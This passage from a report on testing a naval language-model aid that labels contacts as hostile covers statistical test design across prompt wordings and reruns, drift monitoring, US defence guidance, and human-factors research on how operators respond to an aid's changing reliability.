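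The cases and wordings make up the operational profile. The navy could take the cases from patrol records and the wordings from what officers typed during exercises. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists features of real questions that a military test might vary, such as typing errors, jargon and mistaken assumptions. O'Brien, a data scientist at an American defence contractor, warns that even a simple system has more combinations than anyone could test, so testers have to set priorities. Setting them by frequency can mislead, because officers may type fragments only when they are under attack, which is when a wrong label matters most.

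The definition of an error needs similar care. An aid that labelled every contact on these patrols "not hostile" would be right 80 per cent of the time and would pass. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with a model that always predicts no terrorist attack. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm rate. It should state what the aid ought to do when the reports do not settle the question. O'Brien, for example, counts "I don't know" as a success when the source documents do not contain the answer.

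Test cases with known answers may also be unrepresentative. Contacts that somebody eventually identified were probably easier than those nobody identified, so a test based on them may overstate how well the aid performs.

The guidebook advises against replacing percentages with comparisons such as "as well as an experienced officer", because they are ambiguous. The officer could be the best one or an average one, and the comparison could be with that officer's typical or worst performance.

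### Average, worst class or every wording

Suppose the aid's true accuracy depends on how officers ask.

| Class of wording | Share of use | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Full question ("Is this contact hostile?") | 60% | 82% |
| Abbreviated ("contact hostile y/n") | 30% | 78% |
| Leading ("This one's hostile, isn't it?") | 10% | 74% |
| All wordings | 100% | 80% |

The aid meets a threshold of 75 per cent on average, but its worst class falls below it. A threshold for each class is usually the better choice because people have habits, and an officer who always asks leading questions would have an aid that scores 74 per cent on every watch. An average is reasonable if every officer uses a mixture of wordings. The requirement should name the classes in advance, because if testers divide the results into enough groups afterwards, one group will probably fall below the threshold by chance.

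A requirement that applies to every wording is stricter. It could mean that the aid must get 75 per cent of cases right with each wording taken separately, or that for 75 per cent of cases it must be right in every wording. The second is much harder to meet, as GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA showed. Both versions need a fixed list of wordings, because no test can cover every sentence an officer might type.

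The designers could instead give officers a button that always sends the same question. This would remove the variation in how officers ask, but not in how pilots, radar operators and other ships word their reports.

### What more runs and more wordings add

The navy tests the aid on 300 contacts drawn at random from the profile and wants to know how far the measured accuracy could be from the true average. Four kinds of variation contribute to the error.

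| Source | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.09 | Some contacts are easier to label than others |
| Wordings | 0.0009 | Some wordings give better results overall |
| Cases by wordings | 0.04 | A wording helps with some contacts and hurts with others |
| Runs | 0.0291 | The same prompt gives a right answer once and a wrong one the next time |

The four variances add up to 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result from an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time. Two runs of one prompt differ in correctness on 5.8 per cent of cases, which is twice the run variance of 0.0291. Single runs of two different wordings differ on 14 per cent, which is twice the sum of the last three variances. The wording variance means that overall accuracy has a standard deviation of three percentage points across wordings.

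If the test puts N cases to the aid in the same J wordings and runs each prompt K times, then

variance of estimated accuracy = case variance / N + wording variance / J + case-by-wording variance / (N × J) + run variance / (N × J × K)

The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For one wording run once, the sum is

0.09/300 + 0.0009/1 + 0.04/300 + 0.0291/300 = 0.00143

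and the margin is 7.4 points. The table compares this with other ways to test the same 300 contacts.

| Design | Answers to collect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, run once | 300 | ±7.4 points |
| One wording, run 20 times | 6,000 | ±7.2 points |
| Five wordings, each run four times | 6,000 | ±4.4 points |
| Twenty wordings, each run once | 6,000 | ±3.7 points |
| A separate random wording for each contact, run once | 300 | ±4.5 points |

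Collecting twenty times as many answers improves the margin by only 0.2 points if all the extra answers are reruns. Reruns reduce only the last term of the formula, which accounts for 7 per cent of the total when one wording is run once. The wording variance accounts for 63 per cent. It is the smallest of the four variances, but the only one whose contribution does not shrink as contacts are added. If the chosen wording happens to be three points better than average, it shifts the result of the whole test by three points, however many contacts the navy adds. Even with unlimited contacts, a test with one wording would have a margin of 5.9 points.

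Whether the aid passes depends on the margin. Suppose the measured accuracy is 80 per cent and the navy requires the whole margin to lie above 75 per cent. The lower end is 75.6 per cent with five wordings, so the aid passes, but 72.8 per cent with 20 runs of one wording, so it fails.

A tester who overlooked the structure of the test could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The textbook margin of error for a percentage assumes that every answer is independent. For 6,000 answers at 80 per cent, that margin is ±1.0 percentage point, but if the answers come from 20 runs of one wording, the real margin is seven times as wide.

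Using a separate random wording for each contact works surprisingly well, because differences between wordings average out over the 300 contacts. This design needs no more answers than the simplest test and is nearly as precise as running five wordings four times each. However, only about 30 contacts would get a leading question, which is too few to check leading questions against a separate threshold.

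Hit rates have the same difficulty, because only 60 of the 300 contacts would be hostile. With the same variances, five wordings and four runs, the margin for the hit rate would be 8.4 points. The navy could include extra hostile contacts and weight the results to match the real proportions.

Reruns can still help with some aids. Aid B in the first section has the same 80 per cent chance of being right on every case, so its only variance is between runs. Running each of 300 cases 20 times would reduce its margin from 4.5 points to 1.0. If a button always sends the same question, differences between question wordings no longer matter, and a single run of each case would measure accuracy for that question to within 4.5 points.

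The navy would not know the four variances beforehand, but it could estimate them from a pilot test with several wordings and at least two runs of each prompt, since a single run cannot separate run variance from case-by-wording variance. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar analysis to check whether an apparent difference between agents depends on the tasks chosen. The estimate for wordings will be poor if the pilot includes only a few. With five wordings and normally distributed differences, an estimated standard deviation of three points would be compatible with a true value from 1.8 to 8.6. If the true value were six, the margin for five wordings run four times each would be 6.4 points instead of 4.4, and the aid would no longer pass.

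Bad paraphrases also inflate these variances. Somebody has to check that every wording asks for the same label and leaves the facts alone.

### Showing that a serious error is rare

An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time may still have to avoid certain errors almost completely. For example, the navy might require that the aid label a contact hostile in fewer than 1 per cent of cases where reports clearly identify it as a civil airliner.

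Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 per cent. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower, the navy needs enough clean cases to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 cases without a failure, all of them clearly identified airliners. Fishing boats do not count, because the aid cannot make this error with them.

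Even a good aid is likely to fail this test. An aid with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. The navy could use 473 cases and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence and raises that aid's chance of passing to 32 per cent. For an aid to pass most of the time, it has to be far better than the requirement or the test has to be much larger.

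Rerunning a few airliners until there were 299 answers would show very little, though it would be much easier than testing 299 different ones. Suppose the aid always mislabels 5 per cent of airliners, perhaps those whose reports mention a military airfield, and never mislabels the rest. With 299 different airliners, drawn at random, it would almost certainly fail the test. Running 13 randomly drawn airliners 23 times each would also produce 299 answers, but the repeats would add nothing, because the aid would be right every time or wrong every time on a given airliner. It would pass 51 per cent of the time, which is the chance that the 13 include none that it mislabels.

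If all 299 correct answers are about one airliner, they are good evidence that the aid rarely fails on that airliner with that prompt, but no evidence about other airliners. Near-copies have the same problem. Fifty reports made from one flight by changing the call sign are much closer to one test case than to 50.

If testers ask the same question about all 299 airliners, the result applies only to that question. They can make it apply to the whole operational profile by drawing a new wording from the profile for each airliner, which requires no extra test cases.

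### When a test result expires

A new model version voids the test result. An edit to the instructions, a different temperature, a new set of reference documents or a change of serving software may also void it. Pan and colleagues' rule is to retest whatever a change affects, but this is hard to identify in a language model because all the instructions go into the same prompt. A sentence added to improve the labelling of ships could also alter the labels for aircraft. The navy should repeat the whole test unless it has good evidence that a change is harmless.

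The test result can also become outdated while the aid stays the same, if conditions no longer match the operational profile used in the test. For example, the ship may move to waters with more fishing boats, allies may adopt a new report format, or officers may start asking shorter questions.

Silent updates are a particular risk with hosted models, because the provider could change the model or the serving software without changing the name that customers use. The navy could run the model on its own computers, or buy a fixed version and require notice of any change. It can also check for changes by sending the model sentinel cases, which are fixed prompts with known answers, at regular intervals.

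Reruns are useful for this purpose. Both rounds of a sentinel test use the same cases and the same wordings, so three of the four sources of error cancel out and only run variance remains:

variance of the difference between two rounds = 2 × 0.0291 / 300

This gives a margin of 2.7 points, so a set of 300 prompts in one wording can detect a change of about three points, although it measures the aid's true accuracy only to within 7.4 points. Running each prompt four times in each round would reduce the margin to 1.4 points.

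The navy should also count how many individual results changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score. With an unchanged aid, about 17 of the 300 results should differ between two rounds. If 40 differ, something has probably changed, even if the aid is still right 80 per cent of the time.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. With a 95 per cent margin, a daily check would raise about 18 a year when nothing had changed. Widening the limit to three standard deviations, or 4.2 points, would cut this to about one, but smaller changes would take longer to notice. As Pan and colleagues point out, the right balance depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a late detection.

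Sentinel cases stay the same, so they cannot reveal changes in the outside world. To detect those changes, the navy has to monitor the aid in use. The Department of Defense guidebook uses the term "drift" for the resulting loss of performance, and its causes include new missions and an adversary's response to one's own tactics. Testers usually detect drift by comparing recent inputs with the test data, which in this example means looking for changes in the types of contact, the length of reports and the wording of questions. The guidebook notes that this may require recording inputs and outputs that no single mission needs, so the designers have to plan for it early.

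It can also be a warning sign if the aid starts to label twice as many contacts hostile or if officers overrule it more often. Neither proves that the aid is at fault, because there may really be more hostile contacts, or the officers may be wrong. Accuracy on real contacts is the best evidence, but it takes a long time to collect. If ships establish the identity of ten contacts a week, another 300 cases will take 30 weeks.

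### What US defence guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets out how the American armed forces must test AI systems under realistic conditions before and after they enter service. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, so it does not cover an aid like the one in this example. None of its procedures requires testers to rerun or reword prompts. The department planned to extend the manual to generative AI once test procedures for it had matured.

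Much of the manual would still suit such an aid. Test organisations must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Plans must record how models and data have changed between versions. Programme managers must define what will trigger new tests after a system enters service, and testers must support timely detection of drift and rollback to an earlier version. The manual's instruction to testers to allow for random behaviour concerns training, which can produce two different models from the same data. Operators face a different problem, because a single model can give them two different answers.

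The guidebook gives non-binding advice on developmental testing, which takes place while a system is being built. It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy as a discipline" and leaves emerging issues in this area to later editions. Its section on generative AI explains what prompts are but doesn't advise testers to repeat or reword them.

The guidebook's general advice on machine learning comes closer. It warns that very small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs, so testers may be unable to reproduce a test exactly. Slides about the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, similarly describe the outputs of many models as "rarely repeatable". The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because standard experimental designs assume that performance varies smoothly between the conditions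 tested and can miss failures between those conditions. For the worst case, it suggests a deliberate search, using each result to choose the next test.

That is sound advice for the navy's aid. A search for bad wordings could reveal a failure that five randomly chosen wordings would miss. But it cannot show how often officers would encounter that failure, because the wordings were chosen to cause failures. The navy would need the random sample to estimate average accuracy and the search to look for the worst wordings.

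The most relevant advice comes from an article by O'Brien, which is not official policy. O'Brien recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and repeating the test as the system is updated. O'Brien also recommends sending identical prompts repeatedly and plotting the number of different answers, with acceptable and unacceptable answers separated. A system can give several good summaries of the same report without causing a problem, but it should not switch between good and bad answers. Almost any variation in the navy's aid would be a switch of this kind, because the aid gives one of only two labels.

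The department has also published guidance specifically for generative AI. According to *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), an announcement from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the toolkit has 33 additional tools for the risks of generative AI and a guide to help users decide whether the technology suits their needs. The announcement does not mention rerunning or rewording prompts.

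### Whether projects follow the guidance

Written guidance has an effect only if projects follow it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI, including six basic tenets it set out in 2021. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

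GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of these uses, including systems that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other seven expected continuous monitoring.

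These results are a reason for concern, but GAO cautioned that the ten cases cannot show how common the problems are across the department. The survey also took place between June and August 2025, more than a year before publication, and some projects were at an early stage. Officials were not breaking a binding rule, either. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo, not a department instruction.

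The answers about monitoring matter most for the navy's aid. If nobody monitors an aid after deployment, the result of even a well-designed test can become outdated without anyone noticing.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the role and meeting schedule of its forum on responsible AI, and that it address a staff shortage in the division that supports this work, where only three of ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026. Neither recommendation requires testing with repeated runs or reworded prompts. More staff could help projects write better requirements, but they would still need a test method, and the manual's procedures for operational testing do not yet provide one for language models.

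Projects may therefore have to work out their own terms, and contracts are an obvious place to set them. A contract can fix the model version, require notice of updates and give the government access to earlier test results. In a separate report on how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that the Defense Department and three other agencies were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any. GAO gave contract terms on testing as one example of what the agencies could have learned from each other.

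## How operators respond to changing reliability and what they can be told

Some human-factors experiments changed an aid's reliability while people were using it. The best known is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people took part in a computer flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. An earlier report on the work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the details for 24 participants. They kept a target centred with a joystick and switched pumps to hold two fuel tanks at the right level, while an automated routine monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the routine fixed it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice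 that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

For some participants the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5 per cent), and for others it caught nine (56.25 per cent). For the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. In the first block, people with the alternating routine were not significantly better at catching its failures than people with a constant one. They were significantly better from the second block onwards, and after the fourth they caught more than 80 per cent of the failures. People with a constant routine continued to have a low detection rate. According to the 1993 paper, the difference began at about 20 minutes.

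How reliable the routine was mattered much less than whether its reliability stayed constant. Among people whose routine had constant reliability, those whose routine missed seven malfunctions per block did not differ significantly from those whose routine missed two. The alternating routine caught 72 per cent of malfunctions over time, the same as the average of the two constant routines, so one could not have predicted the result from a single reliability figure.

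Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to complacency. People form an early view of an aid whose reliability is constant, and each uneventful block reinforces it. When the researchers switched the aid off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used a constant aid improved but still did worse than those who had used a variable one. The effect depended on workload, since people whose only task was watching the gauges caught failures very efficiently with either kind of aid. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also links complacency to competing tasks, and reports that it affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

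### Variation the operator does not see

The flight simulation does not show that a language model's variable answers will keep its operators alert. In the simulation, reliability changed from one block of time to the next, and anyone who looked at the gauges could see each failure. With a language model, much of the variation is between the answer on the screen and answers the operator never sees, which the same question would have produced on another run or with different wording.

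If the navy's aid from the previous section is right 80 per cent of the time every week, its reliability is constant in the sense of the 1993 experiment, even if a rerun would change many of its labels. Its errors come at irregular moments, as did those of the constant-reliability routines in the experiment. If the experiment is a guide at all, the ship's officers are closer to the people who missed the most failures. An unannounced model update or a move to unfamiliar waters would be more like the alternating schedule, except that an officer cannot check a contact's identity by glancing at a gauge.

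### How large a drop people notice

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. In each scenario, they first got used to the aid's normal reliability, 75 or 90 per cent, over 60 to 100 training trials. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was an unannounced 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought it had become less reliable.

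The table gives the drop at which half the participants would have pressed the button by a given point. The last two columns give the fitted model's estimates of how often a typical participant would have pressed it when nothing had changed.

| Trials watched | Drop needed, 75% aid | Drop needed, 90% aid | False reports, 75% aid | False reports, 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points | 2% | 1% |
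| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points | 7% | 2% |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points | 14% | 4% |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points | 31% | 9% |

The values for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no drop in the experiment was larger than ten points. According to the model, only about 14 per cent of people would have reported a ten-point drop within 20 trials. The 2.5-point figure overstates people's skill. A drop of that size adds two or three errors to the 25 that a 75 per cent aid would normally make in 100 trials, and chance alone moves that number by about four. Many of the reports must have been lucky, since nearly a third of people would have reported a failure anyway.

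People falsely reported drops in reliability less often with the better aid, but by the end a real drop had to be larger before they reported it. Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability leads people to treat the first extra errors as random. They recommend that displays summarise an aid's recent performance so that operators can see scattered errors as a trend.

Real operators would probably do worse, because these participants knew they were looking for a decline and could verify what the aid told them. At ten identified contacts a week, a ship's officers would need ten weeks to see 100 verified cases. Sentinel tests detect a decline much faster, so watching for one is a poor use of officers' attention.

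People can also fail to notice when an aid becomes reliable again. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had people classify vessels with an aid whose reliability switched between high and low. People's estimates of its reliability were inaccurate at first, and after a period of low reliability they continued to underrate the aid once it had improved. They accepted its advice more when they thought it was more reliable than their own judgement, but a period of low reliability weakened the link between what they thought of the aid and how often they followed it.

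### Telling people how good an aid is

Telling people that an aid is imperfect has little effect by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants before they started that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The 2010 review concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to overlook a problem because an aid did not flag it or to follow the aid's wrong advice.

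Giving operators numbers on an aid's reliability seems to help slightly. In Schuler's experiment, people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. Those who knew how likely the aid's alarms and silences were to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had no such information. The benefit may have been small because everyone got feedback after each trial and could learn the same thing from experience. Operators who rarely find out whether an aid was right might gain more from the numbers, but Schuler did not test that.

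People can also discount a reliable cue when another cue from the same aid is less reliable. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3. A red cue meant that the digit was there and a green cue that it was not, and the students got feedback after every image. In two groups, green cues were right 90 per cent of the time. Students gave them no detectable weight when red cues were right 75 per cent of the time, but used them when red cues were right 95 per cent of the time.

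All the groups would have done better by always following the cues. When either colour was right only 75 per cent of the time, the aid was right on about 81 per cent of images overall, well above the crossover point. Yet experienced students detected the digit no better with the aid (d′ of 1.46) than without it (1.41). The cues alone would have given a d′ of 1.93.

Telling people how strong the evidence is behind each piece of advice may not help them use it better. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time at judging whether an image had more orange or more blue dots. They compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own. People's performance was closest to that of the two least efficient models, and was about the same whether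 the aid gave only its verdict or also estimated the strength of the evidence. Other experiments have found that including the strength of the evidence does help.

Warnings about language models have a similar weakness. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with more detailed accounts of the risks of using language models for health information. Among 500 people, the detailed accounts lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. People who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who enjoyed analytical thinking less became less confident. The study measured how people felt about their decisions, not whether the decisions were right, but trusting everything a model produces less does not tell people which answers to check.

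*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying uncertainty in individual answers. In the study, 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One display gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another scored each step of the argument, and a third shaded individual words according to their token probabilities. None reliably improved participants' accuracy. Word shading made them agree with the model more often. Scores for each step lowered their confidence in their own answers, but also led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, so the display partly replaced the checking it was meant to encourage.

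The other study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports that people's confidence in their decisions depended more on how certain the AI system appeared than on whether its advice was correct. Apparent certainty made a difference of about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and correctness about 0.14. Both effects are small, but a display of certainty has to be accurate if it affects people's confidence more than the correctness of the advice does.

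### People who see several conflicting answers

A system can also show people the variation instead of describing it. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages written by ChatGPT and edited by the researchers. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People then answered three questions about what they had read.

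People who saw conflicting passages considered the AI less capable. They also understood the material better in a regression that controlled for how many passages were correct and which came first. Without that adjustment, comprehension scores were about the same with and without conflict. The benefit appeared only among people who read two passages, as conflict among three had no significant effect on comprehension.

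How people changed their minds is more relevant to a decision aid. The table combines the study's counts for people whose first answer differed from the AI's, or from the majority answer if three passages conflicted.

| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, with one dissenting | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

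When all the passages agreed, nearly everybody followed them, even people who had known the right answer. A dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the majority, but it reduced switches to the right answer and switches to a wrong one by about the same amount. The groups were small and the study used only one question, but there is no sign that conflict between passages helped people tell a right majority from a wrong one. Some participants said they chose the answer that appeared more often, the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that matched what they already believed.

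Inconsistency within an answer seems to have a similar effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from an AI system called Theta. When Theta's explanation was inconsistent, average confidence fell from 5.24 to 4.20, but accuracy did not reliably change. Accuracy depended far more on whether Theta was right. People answered correctly 67 per cent of the time when it was and 29 per cent when it was not.

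### A range, or a figure for each kind of answer

Officers could be shown a range instead of the single figure of 80 per cent, but the test of the navy's aid could supply several ranges that mean different things. The margin of error for the average runs from about 76 to 84 per cent with five wordings, and more testing would narrow it. Accuracy by class of wording runs from 74 to 82 per cent, a spread that more testing would not change. The success rate on individual contacts might run from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. An officer who sees "74 to 82% reliable" could easily take it as the chance that the present label is right, when this may be a contact that the aid nearly always gets wrong.

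None of the experiments above gave operators a range across wordings, so the effect of giving one is unknown. A plain statement such as "right on about 80 contacts in 100, but 74 in 100 if the question suggests an answer" would probably be safer. Officers could at least act on that when they type.

Separate figures for each label would be more useful. Suppose the aid labels 80 per cent of hostile contacts and 80 per cent of the others correctly, and one contact in five is hostile. Out of 100 contacts, it correctly labels 16 of the 20 hostile ones and wrongly labels 16 of the other 80 hostile. Then

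share of "hostile" labels that are right = 16 / (16 + 16) = 50%

share of "not hostile" labels that are right = 64 / (64 + 4) = 94%

An officer who knows only that the aid is 80 per cent reliable would trust a "hostile" label far too much. There is reasonable evidence that people can use separate reliability figures for alarms and silences, since Schuler found that they adjusted separately to the accuracy of each. But students have ignored good green cues because the red ones were poor, which suggests that people do not fully separate the two.

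These figures can also go out of date even when the software has not changed. If the ship moves to waters where only one contact in 20 is hostile, the same aid's "hostile" labels will be right 17 per cent of the time. A display that still gives 50 per cent would be badly wrong.

The navy could also list the kinds of contact on which the aid does poorly, such as those with incomplete reports. This would help most with an aid whose errors are concentrated in recognisable cases, like Aid A in the first section. However, the list may also lead officers to stop checking contacts that are not on it.

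### Agreement across runs and wordings

The software could indicate how reliable the model's answer is for the particular contact on the screen, which a figure for a class of cases does not show. It could put the question to the model several times, in several wordings, and display how many of the answers agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of open models, agreement between samples was about twice as good as the model's stated confidence at separating likely right answers from likely wrong ones, but took about ten times as much computation. Stated confidence also changed with the format in which the researchers asked for it.

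Even the best available signal of whether an answer is right, agreement across repeated runs, can be weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course, who ran each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. On a set of very hard science questions with four options, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The overall results imply that it was wrong in about 65 per cent of the remaining cases, so agreement was somewhat informative, but not nearly enough to justify skipping a check.

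Different wordings did not expose all of these errors. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28 per cent of the questions GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who tried them, an average of two or three people per question. In an exploratory comparison, Ding also found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so asking another company's model will not catch every error. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the questions were hard enough that its majority answers were right only 48 per cent of the time. Agreement should be a better sign of correctness on tasks that a model usually gets right, such as the TruthfulQA questions, where GPT-4.1 did much better when its results were consistent across wordings than when they conflicted.

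An aid should therefore not display "5 out of 5 answers agree" on its own, because people will read it as near certainty. In the Nobel experiment, almost everyone followed passages that agreed. If the navy has tested enough cases with the same level of agreement, the display could add how often the aid was right on them. For example, if unanimous labels were right 88 per cent of the time in the test, the officer should see that figure next to the agreement count.

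The software, not the officer, should decide how many times to ask. Suppose an officer suspects that a harmless contact is hostile, and the aid labels it correctly in 80 per cent of independent runs. The chance of getting at least one "hostile" label in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

An officer who is allowed to rerun the question freely, and stops at the first answer that seems right, can thus find support for the mistake two times out of three. This can happen without bad faith. Some participants in the Nobel experiment openly gave weight to the answer that matched their own, and rewording a question until the reply "makes sense" works in much the same way. Fixing the number of runs, and displaying and logging every result, prevents the officer from stopping at a preferred answer.

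### A fixed question

The navy could also standardize the wording by giving officers the single-question button from the previous section. If two officers pressed it for the same contact, the answers they got would differ only because of run-to-run variability or because the reports had changed in the meantime. The reliability figure would also apply to the question officers send, as long as the navy had tested that question.

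The evidence for this is indirect. The paraphrase experiments show that wording changes answers, but none of the studies of operators compared a fixed question with free typing. A template could also cause shared errors. If its wording causes the model to mislabel a certain type of contact, every officer on every ship will get the same wrong label, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The software can reduce this risk by sending several tested wordings each time the button is pressed and flagging any disagreement among the answers. Officers will still have questions that the template does not cover, and if they type those into a free text box, the screen should make clear that the tested figure does not apply to the answers.

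### Training on failures

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found, in experiments with open-ended conversations, that people adjusted to feedback about how helpful an AI system's advice had been, but many kept relying on it despite strong evidence against it. Training would have to overcome this tendency. Reliance fell to a level not significantly above chance only when people were already very confident in their own answer and the feedback showed that the system was consistently unhelpful. The paper concludes that people need feedback on a system's actual failures before they rely on it less.

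Most operators of a language-model aid will rarely get such feedback on the job, so training is the natural place for it. An instructor could show trainees a contact whose identity is known, send the aid the same reports with two wordings of the question, and let them see the aid's label change. Another exercise could use a contact that the aid mislabels every time, so that trainees do not learn to treat a repeated answer as proof. These exercises are a reasonable extrapolation from the experiments, but none of the experiments tested them. A course made up mainly of failures could leave officers underrating a good aid for a long time, as a period of poor performance did in the vessel study.

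### Two officers and one contact

Suppose one officer types "Is this contact hostile?" and reads "not hostile". A second officer, at another console, types "This one's hostile, isn't it?" about the same contact and reads "hostile". Each sees one clear answer from an aid with a reliability figure of 80 per cent. The second officer already suspected the contact was hostile and now seems to have independent support for that suspicion. Unless the officers talk to each other, neither has any reason to think that the aid's answer about this contact is unstable, and a display of past accuracy would not reveal it.

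If they do compare answers, the figures for each class of wording do not settle who is right. The plain question gives the right label 82 per cent of the time and the leading question 74 per cent. Let D be the share of contacts on which the two wordings give different labels. Since exactly one of two conflicting labels is right,

chance that the plain question is right when they conflict = (D + 0.82 − 0.74) / (2D)

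If errors under the two wordings were independent, the labels would conflict on about 35 per cent of contacts, and the plain question's label would be right in 62 per cent of those conflicts. If the labels conflict on only 14 per cent of contacts, the typical rate for two wordings in the navy's test, the plain question's label would be right in 79 per cent of the conflicts. The navy can find out which figure is closer to the truth only by testing both wordings on the same contacts and recording the two results for each contact together. It should also look separately at conflicts in which the leading question produced the label it suggested, because the formula averages over conflicts in both directions.

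Even at 79 per cent, the officer with the better question would have the wrong answer in about one such conflict in five. The officers should therefore go back to the reports on the contact rather than keep asking the aid until its answer matches one of theirs. They can do this only if they know about the conflict, so the software should match questions about the same contact and alert both consoles when the labels differ.
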